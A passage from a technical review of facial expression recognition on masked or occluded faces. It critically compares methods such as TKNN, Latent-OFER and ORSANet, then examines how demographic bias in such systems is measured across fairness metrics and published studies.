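Face parsing gives the model this missing information by labelling every pixel as skin, eye, hair and so on. Yang, Wu and colleagues at the University of Tokyo and its partners retrained a parsing model to recognise masks as well, using an existing parsing dataset that they relabelled automatically. A ViT then processes the covered and uncovered regions separately, and cross-attention between them sets how much each contributes to the expression label (University of Tokyo, *Our paper has been accepted for publication in Pattern Recognition Letters*, 2022). The method outperformed earlier ones on four masked datasets, two with three expression labels and two with seven.

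A model that keeps the covered region instead of deleting it may be able to use the mask's movement, which seems to have helped viewers in Leitner and colleagues' experiment recognise some smiles. The model could learn to do this only from real masks, not from drawn ones.

### Measuring the eyebrows and eyes

Zheng and colleagues tried to improve Swin by adding measurements of the visible part of the face. Their method, TKNN, uses landmarks around the eyes and brows to calculate how far the eyes are open, how high the brows are, and several other distances and angles. A k-nearest-neighbour (KNN) classifier then finds the three training faces with the most similar measurements and uses their labels. Adding TKNN raised the score on masked RAF-DB faces from 79.1% to 85.8%, and on masked LFW faces from 61.5% to 70.3%.

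The program compares Swin's answer with the true label and passes the face to the KNN classifier only if the answer is wrong. No working system could reach these scores this way, because the true label is unknown in use. The procedure also can't lower the score, however bad the second classifier is. A second classifier that picked among the three labels at random would correct about a third of Swin's errors, giving 86.1% on RAF-DB and 74.3% on LFW, both higher than TKNN's results. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that the measurements help. A valid test would combine the two classifiers' answers by a rule that doesn't use the true label.

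Landmarks on covered faces can also look accurate when they are not. TKNN divides the vertical distances by the height of the face, measured down to the chin, which a mask hides. In *emg2face* (2026), a volunteer wore a sleep mask over the eyes and forehead, and the widely used program MediaPipe still reported a face in 99% of video frames. It drew eyes and brows onto the fabric. The drawn eyes never blinked, and the drawn brows rose by 1.0 mm when the volunteer raised their own, compared with 2.3 mm without the sleep mask. A face mask covers the other half of the face, so a landmark program would probably draw a plausible mouth that barely moves.

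Kumar, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *RCFormer*, try to make landmark detection more reliable on such faces. For each patch, their model calculates one token in the usual way and another only from the other patches. If the two differ a great deal, the patch probably doesn't show what the rest of the face would lead one to expect, so the model gives it an unreliability score $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. It then adjusts the attention weight $A_{ij}$ that patch $i$ gives to patch $j$:

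$$\tilde{A}_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}(1-\alpha_j)}{\sum_t A_{it}(1-\alpha_t)}$$

If an eyebrow patch with an $\alpha$ of 0.1 and a mask patch with an $\alpha$ of 0.9 start with equal weight, the eyebrow patch ends up with nine times as much. The model also replaces part of an unreliable patch's features with features calculated from its surroundings. Kumar and colleagues report more accurate landmarks on three standard collections, but they didn't test expressions. A large mask could be a hard case because a patch in the middle may closely match its neighbours, which also show fabric.

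### Rebuilding the hidden region

Another approach is to fill in the covered area and then classify the completed face. Lee, Lee and Yoo (2023), in *Latent-OFER*, first train a detector to find the covered patches. It learns only from uncovered ones. Training pulls their features $\Phi(x)$ close to a central point $c$, and the detector treats a new patch as covered if

$$\lVert \Phi(x) - c \rVert > R$$

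where $R$ is a radius set during training. The detector doesn't need examples of every object that might cover a face, because anything sufficiently unlike a face will fall outside the radius. It classified 98.3% of patches correctly on a test set with pasted objects.

A ViT then makes a first attempt at the missing patches, and a CNN adds detail. The CNN builds each patch from the most similar visible patch, the patch it rebuilt just before and the patch at the mirror position on the other side of the face. Mirroring makes sense when a hand covers one cheek, but it doesn't help with a face mask, which hides both sides. Finally, a classifier combines features of the rebuilt picture with the ViT's tokens from the areas that matter most for expression.

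Lee and colleagues compared Latent-OFER with four ordinary models on faces with objects pasted onto them. Of the four, EAC, a CNN, was best on RAF-DB and AffectNet, and DAN was best on KDEF, a laboratory collection.

| Collection | Model | Uncovered | Pasted objects | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAF-DB | Latent-OFER | 89.6% | 80.1% | 9.5 points |
| RAF-DB | EAC | 88.0% | 78.6% | 9.4 points |
| AffectNet | Latent-OFER | 63.9% | 56.1% | 7.8 points |
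| AffectNet | EAC | 63.2% | 54.9% | 8.3 points |
| KDEF | Latent-OFER | 88.3% | 86.7% | 1.6 points |
| KDEF | DAN | 86.8% | 70.8% | 16.0 points |

The result on KDEF is impressive, but Lee and colleagues trained the detector on KDEF faces. On the two internet collections, Latent-OFER lost about as much accuracy as EAC. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a rebuilding network trained on a single collection may not adapt to others. On naturally covered RAF-DB faces, Latent-OFER scored 84.2%, a point less than MVT reached two years earlier on what appears to be the same set. It is also computationally demanding, with 373 million weights and 156 billion operations per image.

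Better training also can't remove all uncertainty about a covered face, because the same eyes and brows can go with different mouths. *OFER* (2024) generates a set of 3D faces for each covered photograph, with different expressions in the hidden area. A system that rebuilds only one face and classifies it leaves out the other possibilities, so it may report high confidence in an expression based partly on a mouth it generated.

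Reconstructing a partly covered face can even make its expression harder to classify. In *Electromyography-Informed Facial Expression Reconstruction for Physiological-Based Synthesis and Analysis* (2025), a classifier's accuracy averaged 73.5% on uncovered faces and 45.9% on faces partly covered by electrodes. The best of seven reconstruction methods raised accuracy on the covered faces to 60.9%, but five lowered it. Some of these methods output computer-generated 3D faces, which may look too little like the photographs the classifier learned from.

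It may be safer to detect individual muscle movements without drawing the hidden part of the face. *Occlusion-Robust FAU Recognition by Mining Latent Space of Masked Autoencoders* (2022) does this using the internal features of a network trained to fill in missing image patches. With half the face hidden, the paper reports accuracy comparable to that on uncovered faces. If the hidden half includes the whole mouth, though, the network can only infer a mouth movement from visible movements that tend to occur with it.

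Sensors on the skin can measure facial muscle activity that the camera can't see. *Occlusion-Robust Multimodal Emotion Recognition in VR via Fusion of Facial Images* (2026) combines images with electrical signals from the facial muscles for people wearing virtual-reality headsets. This method doesn't work with security cameras alone, because people have to wear the sensors.

### How ORSANet combines parsing and landmarks

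*Rethinking Occlusion in FER* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced ORSANet, a hybrid model that combines several of these ideas. A CNN extracts features from the photograph, a parsing network called SegFace produces a segmentation map of the parts of the face, and a landmark network called MobileFaceNet locates the face's main points. SegFace and MobileFaceNet are pretrained, and their weights stay fixed.

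The segmentation map first adjusts the image features. The model normalises the features $X$ to a common scale and then calculates a multiplier $\gamma$ and an offset $\beta$ for each position from the map $S$:

$$X' = \gamma(S)\cdot\text{Norm}(X) + \beta(S)$$

Where the map shows a hand instead of a cheek, the model can learn a multiplier close to zero, which removes most of what the CNN extracted there. The model applies this step twice, first coarsely and then more finely.

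Cross-attention then combines the adjusted features with the landmarks at several scales. As in POSTER, the landmarks supply the queries and the image supplies the keys. At each scale the model also multiplies the landmark features by a learned number and adds them back in, a step Zhai and colleagues call reintegration.

The last component is a loss, the quantity that training reduces. The usual loss raises the probability of the right label against all the others together. Zhai and colleagues add a second one, DARELoss, which compares the right label only with its strongest rival. If $z_x$ is the raw score of the right label, $P_x$ its probability and $z_y$ the highest score among the wrong labels, then

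$$L = -\log\frac{e^{z_x}}{e^{z_x}+e^{z'_y}} \qquad\text{with}\qquad z'_y = (2-P_x)\,z_y$$

Suppose the model gives a fearful face a score of 1 for fear, 2 for surprise and 0 for each of the other five labels. Fear then has a probability of 18%, and the formula raises the score for surprise from 2 to 3.64 before comparing the two. This roughly doubles the loss, from 1.31 to 2.71, so training works harder to separate fear from surprise. This increase shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the right label. DARELoss has a tenth of the weight of the usual loss.

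The formula fails when the strongest wrong score is negative. Multiplying a negative score by a number greater than 1 lowers it, so the loss gets smaller when it should get larger. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so it doesn't keep the strongest wrong score positive.

### How ORSANet performs on covered faces

Zhai and colleagues artificially covered 10%, 20% and 30% of each RAF-DB test face and tested nine models on the results. The last column gives each model's drop in accuracy between uncovered faces and faces that were 30% covered.

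| Model | Uncovered | 10% covered | 20% covered | 30% covered | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORSANet | 92.28% | 90.51% | 87.87% | 84.02% | 8.3 points |
| POSTER | 92.05% | 89.76% | 86.86% | 82.53% | 9.5 points |
| POSTER++ | 92.21% | 89.52% | 86.95% | 82.16% | 10.1 points |
| CLIPER | 91.61% | 88.56% | 85.94% | 81.74% | 9.9 points |
| CLEF | 91.46% | 89.14% | 85.78% | 81.58% | 9.9 points |
| EAC | 89.99% | 89.05% | 85.57% | 81.32% | 8.7 points |
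| FDRL | 89.47% | 88.36% | 85.36% | 81.22% | 8.3 points |
| EfficientFace | 88.36% | 87.93% | 84.79% | 80.93% | 7.4 points |
| Face2Exp | 88.54% | 88.12% | 84.31% | 80.77% | 7.8 points |

ORSANet has the highest accuracy at every level of covering, and with 30% of the face covered it labels about 46 more faces correctly than POSTER. Zhai and colleagues also say that its accuracy drops the least as the covering grows, which is true between 10% and 30%, where it loses 6.5 points and the others lose 6.8 to 7.7. EfficientFace and Face2Exp lose less when the drop is measured from uncovered faces, but they start about four points lower. ORSANet is therefore still the better choice for covered faces, with 84.0% accuracy compared with EfficientFace's 80.9%.

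Even the hardest of these tests covers less of the face than a mask does. The results can't simply be extended to 50% coverage, because ORSANet loses more with each additional tenth of the face covered: 1.8 points, then 2.6, then 3.9. The position of the covering also matters, and a mask completely hides one of the most useful areas. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy fell more when they hid the areas a model relied on than when they hid the same number of random patches.

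Zhai and colleagues assembled Occlu-FER, a collection of 6,838 training images and 880 validation images in eight categories, to test natural coverings. The images come from existing expression collections and the internet. They show faces behind objects such as hands and glasses, and scenes where a second face intrudes. Zhai and colleagues don't report how many of the people wear face masks, so a score on Occlu-FER doesn't show how well a model reads expressions on masked faces.

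| Model | Naturally covered RAF-DB faces | Occlu-FER |
|---|---|---|
| ORSANet | 87.75% | 68.07% |
| POSTER++ | 87.02% | 66.09% |
| POSTER | 86.82% | 66.82% |
| CLIPER | 86.68% | 67.61% |
| EfficientFace | 85.39% | 65.96% |

On Occlu-FER, ORSANet classifies 11 more images correctly than POSTER and 4 more than CLIPER. It leads the weakest of the nine models by only 20 images, so this collection does little to distinguish them. CLIPER learns from text descriptions as well as images, and Zhai and colleagues suggest that it benefits from gestures and surroundings, which many of the pictures show. If they are right, Occlu-FER partly tests how well a model uses these cues.

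The scores in the RAF-DB column cannot be compared with the scores for MVT and Latent-OFER above. EfficientFace scores 85.4% here but 83.2% in the comparison published with MVT, so either the images or the trained models differ. This difference in scores is almost as large as ORSANet's lead over MVT.

Zhai and colleagues also removed ORSANet's components one at a time.

| Version | RAF-DB, all test faces | RAF-DB, naturally covered | Occlu-FER |
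|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 92.28% | 87.75% | 68.07% |
| Without segmentation map | 92.15% | 85.44% | 67.27% |
| Without cross-attention fusion | 91.99% | 85.35% | 67.32% |
| With a single scale | 92.05% | 85.98% | 67.55% |
| Without landmark reintegration | 92.02% | 86.36% | 67.71% |
| Without DARELoss | 92.22% | 87.43% | 67.82% |

The segmentation map and the cross-attention fusion help most. Each adds more than two points on naturally covered RAF-DB faces and almost nothing on the full test set, as expected of components that handle obstructions. DARELoss adds 0.3 points or less on all three sets, too little to distinguish from chance.

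Without the segmentation map, ORSANet does worse on covered RAF-DB faces than POSTER, so its advantage depends on SegFace parsing the face correctly. Zhai and colleagues show examples of SegFace failing on poor-quality or unusual images, and surveillance footage contains many poor-quality images. Their figure of 6.9 billion operations per image leaves out SegFace and the landmark network, which must both run on every face.

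### Do transformers cope better than CNNs?

Self-attention can in principle ignore a covered patch, and the MVT paper cites evidence that ViTs withstand severe occlusion as a reason for using one. In the direct comparisons on masked expressions, a ViT beat a ResNet50 by an estimated 8 points in Zhu and colleagues' test and by 20 points in Maghari and Telbani's, though differences in size and pretraining may explain part of both gaps.

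Other results suggest the opposite. Zheng and colleagues' Swin model, a transformer, lost 31 points of accuracy on masked faces when it had trained only on uncovered ones. The least affected of Abate and colleagues' CNNs lost the same amount, although Swin had only three labels to choose from. In Zhai and colleagues' graded test, POSTER and POSTER++, which rely heavily on attention, lost more accuracy than EAC, which Li, Nie and colleagues list as a pretrained CNN. Both were still more accurate than EAC at 30%, but by a smaller margin.

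Experiments with objects show that how well a model copes with occlusion depends heavily on its training. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) found that transformers and CNNs were about equally accurate on uncovered vehicles, but transformers did much better when the obstruction was scattered across the picture, like rain. A mask is a single solid block, so this advantage may not carry over. The same paper compared two models with identical architecture and found that one resisted occlusion better, mainly because it was trained on better data and more heavily altered images. In *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion* (2026), a ViT trained from scratch on a small image collection generally did worse than a ResNet. The paper suggests that the collection may have been too small for a transformer but not for a CNN.

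The closest thing to a controlled test with masks is *Masked Face Recognition under Different Backbones*, which studied identity rather than expression. It trained CNNs and ViTs on the same collection of faces, 15% of them masked, then tested whether each network could match pairs of photographs and find the right person in a database.

| Network | Type | Matching pairs | Finding one person among 10,000 | Finding one person among 100,000 |
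|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-100 | CNN | 90.1% | 89.6% | 80.2% |
| ViT-Tiny | Transformer | 89.4% | 91.4% | 83.7% |
| ViT-Small | Transformer | 87.6% | 91.0% | 82.6% |
| ResNet-50 | CNN | 85.0% | 84.6% | 71.9% |

The larger CNN is best at matching pairs, while the two transformers are best at searching. The best CNN and the best transformer are never more than 3.5 points apart. Adding masked faces to the training set made a much larger difference, raising the ResNet-50's score on matching pairs by 12 points. The comparison between CNNs and transformers is also slightly uneven, because ViT-Tiny was trained with help from a larger model. For expressions, the missing experiment would test a CNN and a ViT of similar size on people wearing real masks, after giving both the same pretraining and the same mixture of masked and uncovered training faces.

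## Measuring differences between demographic groups

Overall accuracy can hide differences between demographic groups, just as it hides differences between expressions. If a system labels 90% of men's faces and 70% of women's faces correctly, its accuracy on equal numbers of men and women is 80%, and the gap between the groups is 20 percentage points. To measure this gap, a tester has to choose the groups, determine who belongs to each, pick an error measure and estimate how much of the difference could be due to chance. These choices can greatly affect the results. Of the two largest recent comparisons, one found that age makes the least difference to how well models read faces, and the other found that it makes the most.

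### Deciding who belongs to which group

The groups should match the people the system will be used on, and each needs enough faces to test. Finer divisions can reveal problems that broader ones miss. But the measured gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups tends to grow with the number of groups, even if the model is equally accurate for all of them. A gap across six racial groups is therefore not directly comparable with a gap between men and women.

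Ideally, people report their own age, gender and race. This requires willing participants, so datasets with self-reported information tend to be small, like FACES, which Wang used to study age. Photographs collected from the internet come without this information. *Biased Heritage* (2025) used software to assign groups in AffectNet and calls the results a proxy for what people would ideally report themselves.

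Annotators can instead assign people to demographic groups by looking at the picture. *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias* (2023) defends this on the grounds that an FER system also has only the picture, so it can discriminate only by apparent age, gender and race. This is a good argument when testing how a model responds to appearance, but some people's appearance doesn't fit the categories. According to *THIN* (2020), the gender labels in RAF-DB are 52% female, 43% male and 5% unsure. An early bias study, *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Facial Expression Recognition* (2020), has no results for the unsure faces because it left them out.

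Software is the cheapest but least reliable source of group labels. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) lists published accuracies for two common programs. DeepFace identifies race correctly for 68% of the faces in FairFace, a collection balanced by race. The other program, a model trained on FairFace, identifies race correctly for 93.7% of White faces and 75.4% of other faces. Its accuracy is 94% for gender but only 60% for age range. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) reports better results for the same model on other collections, with 97% accuracy for gender, about 90% for four racial groups and about 86% for age on FACES. Most of the age mistakes were between neighbouring ranges.

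Wrong group labels usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose a model's recall is 80% for group A and 60% for group B. Of the faces that the software assigns to A, 90% belong there, and of those it assigns to B, 70% do. If these mistakes have nothing to do with how hard a face is to read, the measured recalls are 78% and 66%, so a gap of 20 points looks like 12. With $q_A$ and $q_B$ for the two shares of correct assignments, the general rule is:

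$$\text{measured gap} = \text{true gap} \times (q_A + q_B - 1)$$

If a program that assigns faces to demographic groups makes more mistakes on faces whose expressions are hard to read, the measured accuracy gap between groups can grow or reverse. A blurred face, for example, is harder both to assign to a group and to read for expression, so the group that receives more of the misassigned faces may also receive more of the blurred ones.

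### Four measures that can disagree

Most fairness measures were designed for yes-or-no decisions, so testers apply them to one expression at a time, such as angry versus all other expressions. In the formulas below, $Y=1$ means annotators labeled the face angry, $\hat{Y}=1$ means the model classified it as angry, and $a$ and $b$ are two demographic groups.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced two of the measures. Equal opportunity requires the same recall in both groups:

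$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid a, Y=1) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid b, Y=1)$$

Equalized odds requires this and also the same false-alarm rate, which is the share of faces without the expression that the model labels with it:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid a, Y=0) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid b, Y=0)$$

Demographic parity ignores the true labels and requires the model to call the same share of each group angry:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid b)$$

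Treatment equality comes from Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*. It requires the same ratio of misses (false negatives, $FN$) to false alarms (false positives, $FP$):

$$\frac{FN_a}{FP_a} = \frac{FN_b}{FP_b}$$

Here is an invented test with 1,000 faces in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Angry faces labelled angry | 160 | 80 |
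| Angry faces missed | 40 | 20 |
| Other faces labelled angry | 40 | 120 |
| Other faces not labelled angry | 760 | 780 |

The four measures give these results:

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity: recall | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| Equalized odds: recall and false-alarm rate | 80% and 5% | 80% and 13% | No |
| Demographic parity: share labelled angry | 20% | 20% | Yes |
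| Treatment equality: misses per false alarm | 1.0 | 0.17 | No |

Someone in group B who isn't angry is 2.7 times as likely to be labeled angry as someone in group A who isn't. The model's "angry" labels are wrong 20% of the time for group A and 60% of the time for group B. A tester who checked only recall, or only how often the model labels people angry, would miss both differences. If security staff question everyone the system labels angry, false alarms are the main harm, and equal opportunity is the wrong measure because it compares only recall. It would better suit a system meant to notice distressed patients, where the main harm is overlooking someone in distress.

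Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity because it can rule out a perfect model. In the example, 20% of faces in group A are angry, compared with 10% in group B, so a model that labeled every face correctly would violate parity. *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning* (2018) adds that a developer can achieve parity by flipping the model's answers for an arbitrary set of people.

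The other measures treat the annotators' labels as the truth, which is a different weakness. *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition* (2021) found that in RAF-DB, AffectNet and another internet collection, ExpW, annotators labelled women happy more often than men even when their facial movements were the same. A model that reproduced these biased labels perfectly would still satisfy equal opportunity and equalized odds.

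Treatment equality, which compares the ratio of misses to false alarms across groups, can fail even when a model's error rates are identical for both groups. Berk and colleagues give an invented example about parole, in which a program misses 40% of people who will reoffend and wrongly flags 40% of those who won't, for men and women alike. Because twice as many men as women reoffend in the example, the program makes two misses per false alarm for men and one for women. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) points out that the measure's inventors don't name a principle of fairness it is supposed to serve.

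Berk and colleagues conclude that, except in trivial cases, no system can satisfy every kind of fairness at once, mainly because groups differ in how common the outcome is. A tester should therefore choose a fairness measure before seeing the results, based on which mistake would do the most harm.

### How many faces a comparison needs

Some difference between groups appears in every test by chance. For two recalls $r_a$ and $r_b$, measured on $n_a$ and $n_b$ faces that have the expression, an approximate 95% interval for the gap is:

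$$(r_a - r_b) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{r_a(1-r_a)}{n_a} + \frac{r_b(1-r_b)}{n_b}}$$

In the invented example, the measured recall gap is zero, but the margin of error is 10 points because the groups contain only 200 and 100 angry faces. The true gap could therefore be substantial in either direction. The gap in false-alarm rates is 8.3 points, give or take 2.7, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. To measure a recall gap to within 5 points when recall is about 80%, a tester needs about 490 faces showing the relevant expression in each group. The formula assumes that every face belongs to a different person.

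The usual collections fall far short of this for rare expressions. RAF-DB's test set has 74 fearful faces. If their gender and racial mix matches the whole collection's, about 38 are women and 32 are men, and at a recall of 69% for both, the interval for the difference between them is 22 points either way. About six of the 74 would be African-American, so a single face would change that group's recall by 17 points. *A Feature-level Bias Evaluation Framework for Facial Expression Recognition Models* (Lian and Celiktutan, 2025) notes that even the training and test images together contain fewer than 20 fearful African-American faces. Most earlier studies of all seven expressions by age, gender and race used RAF-DB, and several did no significance tests.

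### Seven models compared

*Faces of Fairness* avoids some of these problems by merging AffectNet, FER-2013, RAF-DB and ExpW, the last of which has more than 90,000 images. The merged dataset has 404,755 training images and 22,858 validation images. Hosseini and colleagues used DeepFace to sort the faces into two genders, six racial groups and four age ranges.

None of the four collections is close to balanced. Across all of them, DeepFace labelled 62% of the faces as men and 59% as White, but only 8% as Black and 2% as Indian. Hosseini and colleagues combined seven statistical measures of imbalance into a score from 0 to 100 for each collection. The scores ranged only from 27.9 for FER-2013 to 30.4 for AffectNet, so they give little reason to prefer one collection for training.

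The seven models were three general CNNs (MobileNet, ResNet and XceptionNet), a plain ViT, CLIP, and two specialised expression models, POSTER and CEPrompt, which guides a vision transformer with prompts. For each model, Hosseini and colleagues calculated all four fairness measures for every expression, separately for age, gender and race. They kept each measure's value for the worst expression, averaged the four values, and then averaged the results over age, gender and race. The resulting bias score runs from 0 to 100, with higher scores indicating more bias.

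Of the five general models, ViT had the highest average recall (59.2%) and the highest bias score (19.0). CLIP had the second-highest bias score (16.7), and ResNet had the lowest (14.6). For every model, bias scores were highest for race (20 to 28), lower for gender (13 to 19), and lowest for age (7 to 12). Hosseini and colleagues conclude that accurate models are not necessarily fair, and that transformers are the most biased.

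### Does the ranking hold up?

Treatment equality accounts for more than half of ViT's total bias score. Hosseini and colleagues calculate this measure from error rates instead of counts, so it doesn't depend on how common an expression is. But any ratio becomes unstable when its denominator is small. If two groups differ only in their false-alarm rates, at 0.5% and 1%, the first group's ratio is twice as high, although the difference affects only one face in 200.

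Using the worst expression makes the scores even less stable, since the worst of seven noisy numbers is often the noisiest. The paper's tables are detailed enough to recalculate the scores without treatment equality, with the average over expressions instead of the worst, and with both changes.

| Model | Type | Average recall | Published bias score | Without treatment equality | Average over expressions | Both changes |
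|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Transformer | 59.2% | 19.0 | 12.0 | 8.9 | 5.8 |
| CLIP | Transformer, trained with text | 47.5% | 16.7 | 12.8 | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| MobileNet | CNN | 57.3% | 15.6 | 11.1 | 7.7 | 5.2 |
| POSTER | Hybrid | 62.4% | 15.5 | 11.4 | 7.9 | 5.4 |
| CEPrompt | Transformer with prompts | 61.7% | 15.4 | 11.5 | 8.0 | 5.2 |
| XceptionNet | CNN | 57.1% | 15.3 | 10.7 | 7.5 | 5.1 |
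| ResNet | CNN | 54.7% | 14.6 | 10.7 | 7.8 | 4.8 |

Without treatment equality, all four models that use attention still score higher than the three CNNs, but ViT's lead over ResNet shrinks from 4.4 points to 1.3. CLIP's rank depends on the method, with the highest score in one column and the lowest in another. ViT ranks first or second in every column, so the finding that it has larger gaps than the CNNs is fairly robust to how the score is calculated. But Hosseini and colleagues report no uncertainty intervals, and a difference of about one point could easily arise by chance in a single training run.

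The models were also trained differently. ViT and the three CNNs were trained in full for 30 rounds, while the other three were only fine-tuned for five. For CLIP, fine-tuning changed only the final layer. CLIP recognised only 9% of disgusted faces, which leaves little room for a recall gap between groups, since a model that never recognised disgust would have equal recall for every group.

Part of the measured bias reflects a difference in the labels. Annotators labelled 53% of the faces DeepFace classified as women happy, compared with 35% of those it classified as men. A model that reproduced every label would therefore have a demographic parity gap of about 18 points. The seven models had gender gaps of 13.7 to 16.1 points for happy faces, their worst gender results on this measure.

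The equalized odds scores are also hard to interpret. Equalized odds requires equal recall, as equal opportunity does, and also equal false-alarm rates, so a model with a large recall gap should score badly on both measures. For surprised faces compared by race, ViT scores 25.2 on equal opportunity but 6.0 on equalized odds. Even if the equalized odds score averaged the recall gap with a false-alarm gap of zero, it would be 12.6. The paper gives formulas for when two groups are treated equally but not for combining differences among six groups into one number, so the two scores may combine the groups in different ways.

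Merging the collections can also make recall differ between racial groups even if the model performs equally well on all groups within each collection. Models are much more accurate on RAF-DB than on ExpW, so a group that appears more often in ExpW will have lower recall in the merged data. Reporting each group's results separately for each collection would show whether this happened.

The small age gaps provide almost no evidence about children or older people. DeepFace classified only 0.3% of faces as 15 or younger and 1% as over 54. If the validation set has the same mix, it contains about 70 faces in the youngest group and 230 in the oldest, spread over seven expressions. Hosseini and colleagues also mention a minimum of 1,000 samples per group. If they applied it to the validation images, both groups would be excluded, and the age results would compare people aged 16 to 32 with people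 aged 33 to 53.

The race gaps are better supported, at least for common expressions. For happy faces, which make up 42% of the images, the equal opportunity scores for race range from 8.2 for POSTER to 17.1 for ViT. With so many happy faces, gaps near the top of that range are unlikely to be due to chance. DeepFace's mistakes have probably made the gaps look smaller than they are, unless those mistakes are related to how hard a face is to read. The scores don't show which group each model reads worst.

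### Gaps measured with human group labels

Lian and Celiktutan do report which group had the higher recall, and their group labels were better. They trained eight models on AffectNet and tested them on a subset for which other researchers had asked people to judge age, gender and race. Their main results are for Swin Base, the largest of the three Swin models they trained. The table gives the largest statistically significant recall gap for each expression, listing the group with the higher recall first.

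| Expression | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | None | 11 points (White, Asian) | 15 points (0–3, 20–39) |
| Fear | None | 17 points (Indian, Asian) | 25 points (0–3, 70+) |
| Disgust | 9 points (women, men) | 6 points (White, Indian) | 34 points (4–19, 70+) |
| Happy | 5 points (women, men) | None | 3 points (0–3, 40–69) |
| Sadness | 3 points (women, men) | 12 points (Asian, Indian) | 33 points (0–3, 20–39) |
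| Anger | 9 points (men, women) | 8 points (White, Black) | 30 points (0–3, 70+) |
| Neutral | 2 points (women, men) | 6 points (Black, Indian) | 25 points (4–19, 70+) |

In Lian and Celiktutan's results, gender gaps are the smallest and age gaps are by far the largest, the opposite of the age result in *Faces of Fairness*. The most likely explanation is that their groups include infants and people over 70, who are almost absent from the comparison in *Faces of Fairness*. No racial group has the worst results for every expression. Asian faces have the lowest recall for fear and surprise but the highest for sadness, so averaging over expressions would hide much of the difference.

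Lian and Celiktutan tested each gap by shuffling the labels of the two groups 10,000 times and counting how often the shuffled gap was at least as large as the real one. They counted a gap as significant if this happened less than 5% of the time. The method is sensible, but they first picked the group with the highest recall and then compared the others with it, which makes chance differences look significant more than 5% of the time. With two groups, the rate is about 10%. If a model treated five equally large age groups identically, the difference between the highest and lowest recall would still test as significant nearly half the time. The smallest gaps in the table may therefore be due to chance. The figures for infants and people over 70 are also probably based on few faces.

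Lian and Celiktutan also tested how much guessed group labels distort the results. They trained classifiers on two collections, FairFace and the smaller UTKFace, used them to guess the groups, and repeated the analysis. With guessed gender labels, the analysis always identified the correct better-read group. With guessed race labels, it identified the wrong best-read group for two of the seven expressions using the FairFace classifier and for three using the UTKFace one. With guessed age labels, it was wrong for three and five expressions, respectively. This is a strong reason to distrust age and race results based on software guesses, including those in *Faces of Fairness*.

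Their proposed alternative needs no group labels for the test images. It uses a second set of photographs, called a probe set, whose groups are known but whose expressions need not be. The expression model turns every picture into a vector of 512 numbers, taken from just before its last layer. For an expression $e$ and a group $s$, the method then averages the similarity between every test face with that expression and every probe face from that group:

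$$A(e,s) = \frac{1}{2\,|Z_e|\,|Z_s|}\sum_{z_e \in Z_e}\sum_{z_s \in Z_s}\left(\cos(z_e, z_s) + 1\right)$$

$Z_e$ and $Z_s$ are the two sets of vectors. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If the vectors of angry test faces are closer to those of men in the probe set than to those of women, the method predicts that the model will recognise anger better in men.

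Lian and Celiktutan report that differences in $A$ matched the recall gaps from human labels to within one percentage point on average for every expression. Such a close match is surprising because recall and vector similarity are different quantities, and the paper describes no step that puts them on the same scale. To match the 33-point gap for sadness, sad test faces would need an average cosine with infants' faces about 0.66 higher than with faces of people aged 20 to 39. That would be a very large difference, especially since most sad faces in such collections belong to adults. The method needs independent reproduction before a buyer relies on it, but the results from human labels don't depend on the method.

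Lian and Celiktutan also compared four sizes of ResNet with four transformers, all trained with the same settings. The transformers had larger average gaps between groups, and within each family the gaps shrank as the models grew. This supports the ranking in *Faces of Fairness* and avoids that study's problem of unequal training, although the same settings may still suit one type of model better than the other. Given both studies, transformers trained in the usual way likely have somewhat larger group gaps than CNNs. But the difference is small compared with the gaps found in all the models, so CNNs need testing just as much.

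### Smiling faces labelled as negative

Differences in recall don't capture the error that has attracted the most attention, software labeling Black people as angry when they are not. Lian and Celiktutan link their anger result to research on people who associate Black faces with hostility, but their model missed more angry Black faces. A model with that stereotype would likely miss fewer of them and produce more false positives, which recall doesn't measure.

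The best-known early evidence is Rhue's *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018), which tested two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API, on official portraits of professional basketball players. The players are similar in age and fitness, wear similar clothes and all face the camera, which rules out many other explanations for a difference. Across 400 portraits, Face++ rated Black players twice as angry as White ones on average, and Microsoft's service rated them three times as contemptuous (Rhue, *Emotion reading tech fails the racial bias test*, The Conversation).

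Black players might have smiled less, so Rhue compared players with similar smile scores. Face++ still rated Black players angrier at every level of smiling. For example, it gave Darren Collison and Gordon Hayward almost the same smile score, 48.7 and 48.1 out of 100, but rated Collison 27% angry and Hayward 0.13%. With Microsoft's service, the difference appeared mainly when the expression was ambiguous and disappeared as the smile widened. The smile scores came from the same kind of software as the emotion scores, so they may be biased too. Average scores also don't show how often the final label would change, and tripling a very low contempt score still leaves it very low. The results are for the 2018 versions of both services, so they are not evidence about current products.

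Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, looked for the same problem in two newer research models, one trained on RAF-DB and the other on AffectNet. They ran both on FairFace and sampled 2,650 predictions, about 360 to 400 for each of seven racial groups. They then checked by eye whether the faces labelled angry, sad, contemptuous or disgusted were smiling or neutral.

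| Apparent race | Smiling, among faces labelled negative | Neutral, among faces labelled negative |
|---|---|---|
| White | 23.4% | 32.7% |
| Latino | 29.8% | 42.7% |
| Black | 33.0% | 51.2% |
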